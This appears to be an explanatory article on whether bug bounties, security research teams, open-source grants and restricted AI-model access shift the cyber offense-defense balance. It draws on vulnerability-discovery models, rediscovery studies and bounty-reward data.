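# Do Developer-Funded Defensive Security Programs Shift the Offense-Defense Balance?

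## What are these programs, and what would shifting the balance mean?

Software companies and AI labs spend money on finding security flaws before criminals and spies do. They pay outsiders who report flaws, employ their own researchers, give grants and free tools to open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse), and, most recently, let selected defenders use AI models that are not available to the public. They often claim that this spending does more than fix individual flaws. OpenAI, the lab behind ChatGPT, launched its grant program to "change the power dynamics of cybersecurity". Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, describes its early-access program in *Project Glasswing* (2026) as a step toward "giving defenders a durable advantage". Both claims are about where defenders stand relative to attackers. A company can fix many flaws without changing that, and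 explaining why requires some terms.

### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to break its security. React, a code library from Meta that developers use to build websites, had a serious one. *CVE-2025-55182* (Schaumann, 2025) lists four affected releases, starting with 19.0.0, and attributes the flaw to servers unpacking data from incoming web requests in an unsafe way. A stranger could send a crafted request and run their own code on the server without a password.

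The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it privately to Meta on November 29, 2025. Somebody then has to check the report, because not every report describes a real flaw. The true positive rate is the share of checked findings that turn out to be real. Next, somebody has to write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In an open-source project, this is done by a maintainer, often a volunteer, who looks after the code and decides on its fixes. The fix rate is the share of findings that have a patch, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator is every finding or only the confirmed ones.

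Davidson (2025) recounts in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that Meta's React team and Vercel, the company behind a popular framework built on React, released the patch and published the flaw on December 3. This was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Publication puts the flaw in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, where each entry is a CVE. Mosk (2026) explains in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that large makers such as Microsoft and Google issue their own CVE numbers. They typically reserve a number when they accept a report or confirm a flaw, and release the record later, usually with the fix. The catalog therefore includes only flaws that people chose to disclose, not those that nobody has found or that somebody is keeping quiet about.

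A patch protects only the users who install it, and attackers learn from its publication that there is a flaw to look for. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to carry out an attack. According to Davidson, a working public exploit for the React flaw began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure. On December 5 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, meaning in real attacks. According to the copy of that entry in the GCVE database, ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, have also used the flaw.

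Known attacks began at most two days after the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. For businesses that had not yet updated, the React flaw was now an n-day, meaning it was publicly known or already fixed but still usable against them. If attackers had used it before December 3, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has a fix.

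CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates disclosures between finders and makers, divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A table in its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the finder, reporter, maker and coordinator tasks in the earlier phases, but only the organization that runs the software has a task in deployment. A bug bounty can therefore pay someone to find a flaw in a web server, but it can't make a hospital that runs the server install the update.

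### Who pays, and for what

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The company whose product has the flaw pays only for valid reports, so it gets outsiders' labor without paying for the weeks when they find nothing. It also learns about the flaw privately. The pool of outsiders is large. Mosk counts about 7,200 external people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024.

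Some large companies also employ full-time researchers to find flaws in other firms' software as well as their own. Google's Project Zero and Cisco's Talos both publish flaws in other companies' products. Murphy and Stone attribute this work to self-interest, because state-backed hackers often attack these companies, the companies depend on code that other people wrote, and a breach can affect millions or billions of their users.

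These programs give grants and free tools to open-source projects and to people who build defensive software. OpenAI's $1 million fund pays out in increments of $10,000, as cash or credits for OpenAI's models, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations when it launched Project Glasswing. The funder gets more secure versions of code that it probably uses itself. Credits also appeal to an AI lab because recipients can spend them only on the lab's product.

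Restricted access means giving vetted defenders an AI model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that the public cannot use. The lab pays at first and may earn money later. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its Claude Mythos Preview model. It set a price for participants once the credits end of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. In October 2026 it announced that members would move into a standing program with three tiers of access for security professionals. All four kinds of program also bring useful publicity to whoever funds them.

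An AI lab differs from an ordinary software maker because its product is a tool for finding flaws in anyone's software, whoever is using it. When a browser company buys a bug report, it makes its own product safer and gives attackers very little unless they study the patch. Anthropic writes that the capabilities that make its models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them valuable for defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise cites tools for detecting vulnerabilities as an example of defensive work that may also help malicious actors.

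Restricted access is an attempt to deal with this by giving defenders a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. The product page for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* uses the phrase "a head start", which is a much smaller promise than a durable advantage because a head start ends. The advantage lasts only if defenders use that time to do something attackers cannot undo once they catch up.

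### The offense-defense balance

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from military studies. In its simplest form, it compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a standard version from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to attack successfully against a defender who has invested $1 million. In software, a shift toward defense would mean that the same break-in costs the attacker more than before for each dollar spent on defense.

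Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell University, found that people who argue about the cyber balance mean at least three things by it: the relative cost of offense and defense, the payoff per unit of effort, and the advantage of moving first (*Author's Response to Article Review 83*, 2017). She proposes comparing the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she also argues that a balance exists only for a specific operation between specific adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole.

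Her test case was Stuxnet, the US-Israeli malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and the defenders only tens of millions, so defense had the advantage on cost alone. But both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear program at something like $10 billion a year, so cost probably mattered little to either, and making an attack more expensive does little to stop an attacker who is willing to pay for it.

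These were order-of-magnitude estimates, made in hindsight, for one of the best-documented attacks ever. Failed attempts add to the cost of a break-in, but intruders rarely reveal them. Slayton asked an organizer of a US National Security Agency defense exercise how many attempts a successful breach had taken, but the organizers had not collected the data. This lack of data helps explain why the general question remains open. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the literature and reports that scholars appear to lean toward the view that cyberspace favors offense, but have not reached a consensus.

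Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more, a narrower question that is more useful for judging security programs. A fixed ratio such as 3:1 cannot show this, because it assumes that $6 million beats $2 million just as $3 million beats $1 million. In their counterexample, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a defender who pays for the whole length gets far more than twice the protection.

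For software they imagine a system with N vulnerabilities. Attackers put in effort A and defenders effort D, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. Defenders patch what they find. The two sides search independently, so each flaw that the attackers find has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one that the defenders missed. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers know is therefore

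A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D is larger than N. (Garfinkel and Dafoe call all of these zero days, whether or not anyone has used them in an attack yet.) With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws both sides find | Flaws only attackers know |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 |
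| 90 | 81 | 9 |

At low effort the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. The middle column counts rediscovery, when a second party independently finds a flaw that is already known to someone else. Defenders' work hinders attackers only in these cases. Past the halfway point, defenders miss fewer flaws as effort increases, so more investment helps them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

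The effort attackers need follows the same curve. Suppose they want nine flaws that defenders haven't found. If defenders find 10, attackers must also find 10. If defenders double their effort and find 20, attackers need to find 11.25, only an eighth more, so the extra defensive work achieves little. But when defenders go from 80 to 90, attackers have to go from 45 to 90.

Nobody can tell from the public record which row describes real software, because N is unknown. Mosk studies more than 176,000 CVEs, but these include only the flaws that people disclosed, not all the flaws that existed.

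The model also leaves a lot out, as its makers say. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but Murphy and Stone point out that real systems change all the time and even bug fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. It also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools and so tend to find the same flaws, rediscovery becomes more common, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show favors defenders. Murphy and Stone's main complaint is about who counts as a defender, since only organizations that invest can reach the favorable end of the curve, and a great many barely invest.

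Effort on one side may also change effort on the other. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI, where the attacker's AI works by eroding existing defenses. The more the defender has deployed, the more there is to erode, so defensive spending raises the attacker's return on further investment. This result is theoretical, and no one has yet measured the size of the effect in practice.

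There is a more practical reason to doubt that attackers and defenders gain equally from the same tools. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an exploit either works or fails, which gives an automated system a signal it can learn from. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the very outage it was meant to prevent. A human has to approve each step, which slows defenders down.

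### Output, harm prevented and a shift in the balance

A program's output is what it produces: reports, confirmed flaws, patches. Output is easy to count, and it is what companies usually announce.

Harm prevented means the attacks and losses that would have happened without the program. A patch prevents harm only if attackers would have found and used the flaw, and only for users who install it in time. Both conditions often fail. In Mosk's data, about 1% of disclosed vulnerabilities were known to have been exploited within two or three months of publication. The data do not show whether or when users installed patches.

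A shift in the balance is a change in what attackers must spend to succeed relative to what defenders must spend to stop them. A program can do well on output and on harm prevented without achieving this, as the first two rows of the table show. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, and the maker's research team and the attackers each find 10 a year. Then a new AI model goes on sale to everyone and doubles the number of flaws each side finds for the same money. The team now patches 20 flaws a year instead of 10, so its output has doubled. Of the flaws that attackers find, 4 are already fixed, up from 1. If attackers would have used every flaw they found, and users install the patches promptly, that prevents three more attacks each year. But attackers with the same budget now find 16 unpatched flaws a year, up from 9. To bring that back down to 9, the team would have to find 55 flaws a year.

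## When does fixing a flaw prevent an attack?

A patch prevents an attack only if attackers would have used that flaw and users update in time. Even then, attackers may switch to another flaw. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) looked for evidence that the effort going into finding and publishing flaws was making software safer. It found so little that it suggested moving some of that effort elsewhere.

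### Rescorla's argument

Rescorla compares two ways a flaw can be discovered. In the first, a well-meaning researcher finds it, and the maker publishes it together with a patch. Attackers then learn about the flaw and break into the systems of people who have not updated, causing damage C_pub. In the second, an attacker finds the flaw first and uses it secretly until somebody notices, causing damage C_priv. The maker then publishes a patch, and attackers target people who have not updated, as in the first case, so the total damage is C_priv + C_pub.

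Now take a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it costs C_pub for certain. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. Publishing therefore reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is 5%, the quiet phase would have to do more than 19 times as much damage as the public phase. Rescorla thought the quiet phase was probably less damaging, because few attackers know about the flaw then and heavy use would expose it. He cites an estimate that a flaw leaks about a month after attackers discover it.

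One weakness of the inequality is that it assigns the same public cost to a flaw that an attacker sought out to use and a flaw that attackers only read about in a security bulletin. Mosk's figure of about 1% exploited suggests that attackers ignore most of the flaws they read about, so the public cost of publishing an average flaw could be far lower than that of a flaw attackers chose.

Rescorla spent most of his effort estimating p, the chance that someone finds a given flaw again. If people find flaws in random order, p cannot be higher than the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. That share is large only if searching uses up the supply of flaws, in which case reports about any one version of a program should decline as it ages. He looked for this decline in ICAT, a US government index of published flaws, and found no statistically significant one for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1,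 FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave flaws a half-life of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years (the paper gives both figures).

Rescorla also considered the case most favorable to publishing, where an attacker eventually finds every flaw. Publishing then affects only when the break-ins happen, and most people would prefer later. If harm a year away counts for 3% less than harm today, publishing is worthwhile only when discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher. If it counts for 12% less, the difference has to be at least 52%. Rescorla doubted that the difference was that large.

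He criticized the routine publication of more flaws of familiar kinds. He made an exception for research into new kinds of flaw, automated discovery and defenses against attack, and he thought faster patching would probably be worthwhile.

### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Rescorla acknowledged that his data were poor. People who report a flaw often test only recent versions of the program, so an index like ICAT can make old flaws look new. *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, avoided this problem by using OpenBSD, an operating system with a public record of every change to its code. The study traced 140 flaws, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them.

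Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. A model fitted to the reports estimates that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the period. If that is right, the old code was past the halfway point on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, beyond which more searching favors defenders.

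The old flaws surfaced slowly, though, with half taking at least 2.6 years. The other 53 flaws arrived with later versions, so new code was adding flaws while people removed old ones. The drop in reports could also be partly due to people searching less, which cannot be ruled out because flaw reports do not record the hours spent searching.

OpenBSD was also a deliberately favorable choice, since its developers care about security more than most. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if vulnerability reports were not declining there, they probably weren't declining anywhere. They did find a decline, but that doesn't show the same for software whose developers pay less attention to security. The study does refute the strongest version of Rescorla's worry, that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively endless in all software.

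### How often do two people find the same flaw?

One can also estimate p by counting how often different people independently find the same flaw, instead of inferring it from the supply of flaws. In a mailing-list thread named after Rescorla's paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the flaws he found were very much the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

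A year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws whose discoverers Microsoft credited, 14 (7.7%) had each been found independently by two or three people. This is probably an undercount, because people have little reason to report a flaw once Microsoft has patched it.

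Ozment also explains why such coincidences should be common. People use similar tools, search the same small security-critical parts of a program, and all start looking for a new kind of flaw when somebody publicizes it. Each of these undermines the assumption that people find flaws in random order.

Two larger studies from 2017 produced very different estimates. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports for 2,679 mostly high-severity flaws in four projects. In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used much rarer data, the records of about 200 exploits from a private group they call BUSBY, going back to 2002. They checked how often outsiders found and disclosed the flaws that these exploits relied on.

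| Study | Flaws examined | Who found them again | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Another person reporting to Microsoft | 7.7%, before the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | Another party reporting to the same maker | 12.7% overall, from 3.5% (OpenSSL) to 21.9% (Android) |
| Ablon and Bogart | About 200 behind one group's exploits | Anyone who disclosed them | 5.76% in a median year, 40% over 14 years |

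The gap between the rediscovery rates is widest over short periods. Within three months of the original report, 20.2% of the Android flaws had been found again, while the median rate for the BUSBY exploits over 90 days was 0.87%.

Much of this probably comes from the kind of flaw in each sample. BUSBY's researchers kept flaws that they could turn into working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different methods. Herr and colleagues include flaws found by fuzzers, programs that feed junk data into software until it crashes, and they count Google's fuzzing system as one of the finders. Anyone who runs a similar fuzzer is likely to hit the same flaws. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues also suggest that the kind of flaw matters. Researchers found 16.9% of its most severe flaws more than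 once, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

Counts of duplicate discoveries also depend on record-keeping. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. That makes the 3.5% figure for OpenSSL hard to trust. Herr and colleagues can also count duplicates only until the maker publishes a patch, while Ablon and Bogart could follow a secret flaw for years.

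To judge a defensive program, we need the share of *defenders'* flaws that *attackers* would also have found. Neither number measures quite that. Ozment, and Herr and colleagues, mostly count honest reporters finding the same flaws as other honest reporters. Ablon and Bogart do compare exploit developers with everyone else, but they measure the share of the exploit developers' flaws that others also found. The direction can make a big difference. Suppose defenders find 50 flaws in a product, attackers find 10, and 5 are on both lists. Defenders have found half of the attackers' flaws, but attackers have found only a tenth of the defenders'.

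A program also deserves less credit for finding a flaw if another honest person would have reported it to the maker anyway. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, ties the value of a report to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

The RAND data count against Rescorla on how long exploits stay secret. The BUSBY exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery, and an estimated quarter of them last more than 9.5 years. If attackers can use a flaw secretly for years instead of a month, C_priv could be much larger than he supposed. But an exploit can also stay secret because nobody uses it. One exploit-development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of the exploits it built went unused.

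### When attackers switch to another flaw

If attackers would have found a flaw, fixing it hurts them only to the extent that it is hard to replace. Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap in their data, and both may be true. Flaws may be so common that another is usually available, or so hard to find that two parties rarely find the same one. Attackers who lose a flaw in a program that has many will soon find another. Losing one could set them back by months if flaws are scarce, but defenders will then seldom find the one that attackers hold.

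Ablon and Bogart think attackers can easily replace a flaw that has been fixed, writing that any serious attacker can obtain an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Once BUSBY's researchers had an exploitable flaw, they needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. That figure excludes the time spent searching for the flaw, so it understates how long a replacement takes. It also comes from a single skilled group.

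Ordinary criminals seem to switch exploits less readily. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) uses data collected from inside a prominent Russian cybercrime market. Sellers charged at least as much for exploits as legitimate bounty programs pay for flaws, and they introduced new exploits more slowly than people often assume. Market activity correlated strongly with the use of exploits in real attacks. Criminals who pay these prices and keep using the same exploits for a long time lose something when users install a patch. How much they lose is unclear, because a correlation cannot show what buyers do after an exploit stops working.

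Defenders can also deal with the flaws attackers would use instead. Miller (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, replied to Rescorla that developers who treat each flaw as an isolated defect may well leave many similar ones behind. They do better if they search for the common mistake and repair every instance, which often takes little extra work. OpenBSD's developers also added protections that scramble where programs store data in memory and detect some kinds of tampering. These make many of the remaining flaws less severe, including those nobody has found yet. Ozment and Schechter could not measure that benefit because they were counting reported flaws. A program that announces only its number of fixes also omits it, and may be leaving out the work that does most to make attacks harder.

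### How patches help attackers

A patch shows where the flaw was, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which instructions changed, and work out what kind of input the old version handled badly. If the patch adds a check on message length, for example, the attacker tries sending the old version a message that is too long. Anyone can read the change in an open-source project, but for closed programs the attacker has to reconstruct it from the finished software. In 2004, Rescorla could cite only persistent rumors that attackers did this.

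Only one person needs the skill to write a tool that exploits a flaw, because others can use it once it is released. Rescorla cites earlier research by Browne and colleagues, who found that break-ins stay fairly rare while attackers have only a description of the flaw, then increase dramatically after somebody releases such a tool. For the React flaw, a tool took about 30 hours to appear.

Makers of closed software can hide a security fix among other changes in a regular release, although Rescorla was unsure whether they could hide it well enough. When a fix can't be hidden, the remedy is to install patches faster. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Jackson (2022) used simple mathematical models to compare the effects of speeding up each step. They found that better tools for discovering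 flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either.

Installing patches faster can reduce exposure more than writing them faster. If a maker takes a week to write a patch and a customer takes a month to install it, the customer is exposed for about 37 days after the report. A tool that writes the patch in one day cuts this to 31 days. Halving the installation time instead cuts it to 22, and also shortens the period when attackers can study the patch but the customer hasn't installed it. Lohn and Jackson's results come from models rather than observed attacks, so they depend on the rates used as inputs.

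### A worked example

All of this can go into one calculation. The inputs below are illustrative, although the 5% is close to Ablon and Bogart's yearly figure.

Suppose a program finds 1,000 real flaws, makers patch 60% of them (600), and attackers would otherwise have found and used 5% of those (30). If 70% of users update before an attack, the benefit is the same as protecting every user from 21 flaws (30 × 0.7).

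The other 570 patches fix flaws that attackers would never have found. Suppose attackers study the patches and build exploits for 2% of these flaws, or 11.4. The exploits work only against the 30% of users who have not updated, so the harm is 11.4 × 0.3 = 3.4 flaw-equivalents. The net benefit is about 17.6.

In general, for N real flaws, with a share f patched, a share r that attackers would have found, a share u of users updating in time, and a share w of the newly revealed flaws that attackers exploit, the net number prevented is

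N × f × [r × u − (1 − r) × w × (1 − u)]

| Case | Prevented | Caused by patches | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% patched, 70% update in time | 21.0 | 3.4 | 17.6 |
| 6% patched, 70% update in time | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 60% patched, 32% update in time | 9.6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% patched, 70% update in time, attackers exploit 20% of revealed flaws | 21.0 | 34.2 | −13.2 |

When makers patch only 6% of the flaws, the benefit falls by a factor of ten, even though the program can still announce 1,000 discoveries. Slow updating reduces the benefit just as much. The 32% in the third case is the UK survey's figure for businesses with a two-week update policy. If it were the real update rate, the benefit would fall by about nine-tenths.

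In the last case the program does net harm. Rescorla thought this possible but concluded only that the data showed no benefit large enough to justify the effort. With the other inputs unchanged, the net benefit turns negative once attackers exploit more than about 12% of the flaws that patches reveal to them. The first case has a positive net benefit, even though attackers would have found only 5% of the flaws, because it assumes, unlike Rescorla's inequality, that they ignore nearly all the rest.

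The formula treats all flaws and all users as equally important. It ignores the protection that people who update late still get against later attacks, so it understates the long-run benefit of patching. It also assumes that attackers who lose a flaw don't replace it. If they easily replace half of them, the 21 becomes 10.5 and the net benefit in the first case drops to about 7.

AI affects all of these inputs. It raises N, the number of real flaws found, and the benefit grows in proportion as long as maintainers keep up with the repairs. But the patched share, f, may fall, because maintainers have to check each report and approve each fix. Models that write good patches would reduce this work, while models that produce plausible but wrong reports would add to it.

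The share of flaws that attackers would have found, r, probably rises, since more attackers can search and similar models tend to find the same flaws. A higher r makes a defensive program look better without making anyone safer. Suppose r goes from 5% to 20%, so attackers would find 200 of the 1,000 flaws instead of 50. The program then prevents four times as much harm (84 flaw-equivalents instead of 21), but its users also face four times as much (116 instead of 29), before counting any exploits built from patches.

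AI is likely to raise w as well. Chismon argues that tasks with a clear success signal suit automated attackers, and comparing two versions of a program and testing inputs until one works is such a task. The update rate, u, is harder for AI to improve, because whoever runs the software still has to install the patch. AI also makes it easier for attackers to switch to another flaw after one is patched, because a model that finds flaws easily can find replacements too. Replacements become hard to find only if defenders use the same models to remove most of a program's flaws faster than its developers add new ones.

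## Do bug bounties reduce harm?

Early researchers studied whether bug bounties were a cheap way to find flaws, and concluded that they were. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, or about $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox, or about $3,000 each. Bounty hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

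The rewards came to $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, Network Computing reported, while a developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. So each company got about a quarter of its fixes for roughly the cost of employing one developer. That cost excludes staff time spent checking reports, including incorrect ones.

Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* found similar costs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for other organizations, using data from late 2018 and early 2019. The average program cost about $84,000 a year, which is more than the cost of one extra software engineer but less than the cost of two. It received 156 valid reports a year, about 13 of them critical. But we can't tell from any of these costs whether attackers would have used the flaws.

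### Do bounty hunters find the flaws that attackers use?

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* covers 25,358 valid reports of flaws in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 in Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders sent in 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones. The companies' own staff and tools produced the rest.

The study uses rediscovery to judge how hard flaws are to find. It compares stable releases, which most people use, with development releases, which mainly testers use.

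| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Share of flaws found again | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Average days until patched | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

In Chromium, 6.5 times as many outsiders reported flaws in stable releases as in pre-release versions, and those flaws stayed unpatched 6.5 times as long, but they were rediscovered only twice as often. In Firefox, more people also reported flaws in stable releases, yet the rediscovery rate was lower there. The study concludes that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because testing removes many of the easy ones before release. If so, testing forces attackers to search harder for a way into an ordinary user's browser.

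But the table includes only people who reported something, not everyone who searched. Because insiders produced more than half of the reports, much of the benefit came from testing in general. The bounty itself added only what outsiders found that insiders would have missed or found too late.

There is some evidence that outsiders find different flaws from insiders. The two groups' reports differed significantly in severity, type of mistake, affected component, programming language and release. In Chromium, for example, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside its assigned memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already freed. Outsiders also reported more of the critical flaws. But insiders might still have found the same flaws a few months later.

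The study identified only 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, about 0.2% and 0.4% of the distinct flaws in the data. These counts come from the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and from developers' comments, so they exclude any attacks that nobody noticed.

The exploited flaws were more severe than those outsiders reported and more often in stable releases. In Chromium, all 37 exploited flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports, and 71% were high severity, compared with 45%. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. The study recommends that companies use rewards to steer bug hunters toward the kinds of flaws attackers exploit.

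Part of this gap is probably a good sign. If a hunter finds a flaw in a development release and the maker fixes it before most people get that version, attackers never get to use it against them. That report adds to the gap in the statistics, even though it may be the most useful kind. The study suggests rewarding more work on development releases.

Attackers also seem to exploit the same kinds of programming mistake that appear in the other flaws. The study found no significant difference between the two groups, although 55 exploited flaws are too few to reveal a small one. However, XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often, appeared in relatively few of the bounty hunters' reports.

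Even a perfect match between the two lists would not show how many attacks the bounty prevented. Exploited flaws are the cases where defenders were too slow, and no catalog records prevented attacks.

### Does paying more bring in better reports?

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty program, after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the lowest tier got no increase. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. All six researchers have Google affiliations, which gave them access to internal data on 957 flaws. For comparison, they also tracked two other Google programs that had not changed their rewards.

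| Kind of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.50 → 4.67 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Elasticity is the percentage increase in flaws reported divided by the percentage increase in the average reward. A value of 0.21 means that doubling the reward brings in about 21% more reports. For Tier 0 flaws the estimate was 7.24, but the interval is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because hardly any such flaws were reported before the change. The comparison programs showed no significant change for any kind of flaw.

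The evidence that the higher rewards caused the increase is weaker. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, beyond any existing trend, and found one of about 2.3 more Tier 0 flaws a month. The jump was not statistically significant for high-severity flaws or for all flaws together, so the rise from 9.88 to 15.33 may partly reflect an earlier trend. The test could also miss a real effect, since a serious flaw can take months to find.

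Google also complicated the analysis by launching a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, roughly 40% of the earlier total, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 flaws and exceptionally good reports remained. In December, Google gave some of its best hunters a large grant, which may have drawn them away from ordinary reporting and hidden part of the effect.

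Google's average monthly payments for high-severity flaws rose from about $23,000 before the change to about $116,000 after it. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports, each additional high-severity flaw cost about $17,000, over seven times the old average payment per flaw, because Google also paid more for the reports it would have received anyway. If attackers would have found and used 5% of these additional flaws, the rate in the earlier worked example, Google paid about $340,000 for each flaw it kept from attackers. That could still be a bargain for a company with so many users, but a small software maker might get more from spending the money on faster repairs.

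Other data also suggest that hunters respond weakly to money. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated a low elasticity for programs on HackerOne. An earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, put the median between 0.1 and 0.2, close to Google's figure for all flaws. Walshe and Simpson found almost no correlation between a program's average bounty and the number of reports it received. These results are compatible with the Google study, because higher rewards may improve the mix of reports even if they seem to attract few extra ones.

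Google's program may have improved partly by drawing researchers away from other programs. The number of newcomers stayed about the same after July 2024, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think some of this group may have come from other companies' bounty programs, though they cannot confirm this with their data. Experienced hunters also shifted toward the most valuable targets, and the share of Tier 2 flaws fell by half.

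Older evidence suggests that programs compete for hunters. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public HackerOne programs in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* In their simplest model, each new program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program that month. The decrease was smaller for older programs.

The rate of discovery also fell as programs aged, roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. After ten weeks, it was about 40% of the rate after one week. Hunters may have used up the easy flaws, or they may just have moved on to newer programs. Attackers would also face a harder search in the first case, but not in the second.

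If a company draws a bug hunter away from a competitor, its own report count overstates the overall benefit. The move reduces total harm only if attackers were more likely to use the flaws the hunter finds there than those the hunter would have found at the competitor. Paying more can still increase total effort if it persuades hunters to search for longer or new people to start.

### How a bounty could reduce attacks

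These studies of costs and rewards all measure reports or payments. Only the Chromium and Firefox study also includes attacks, and only to compare exploited flaws with reported ones. None of the studies compares break-ins before and after a company started a bounty, or at similar companies with and without one. The argument that bounties reduce attacks therefore relies heavily on theory.

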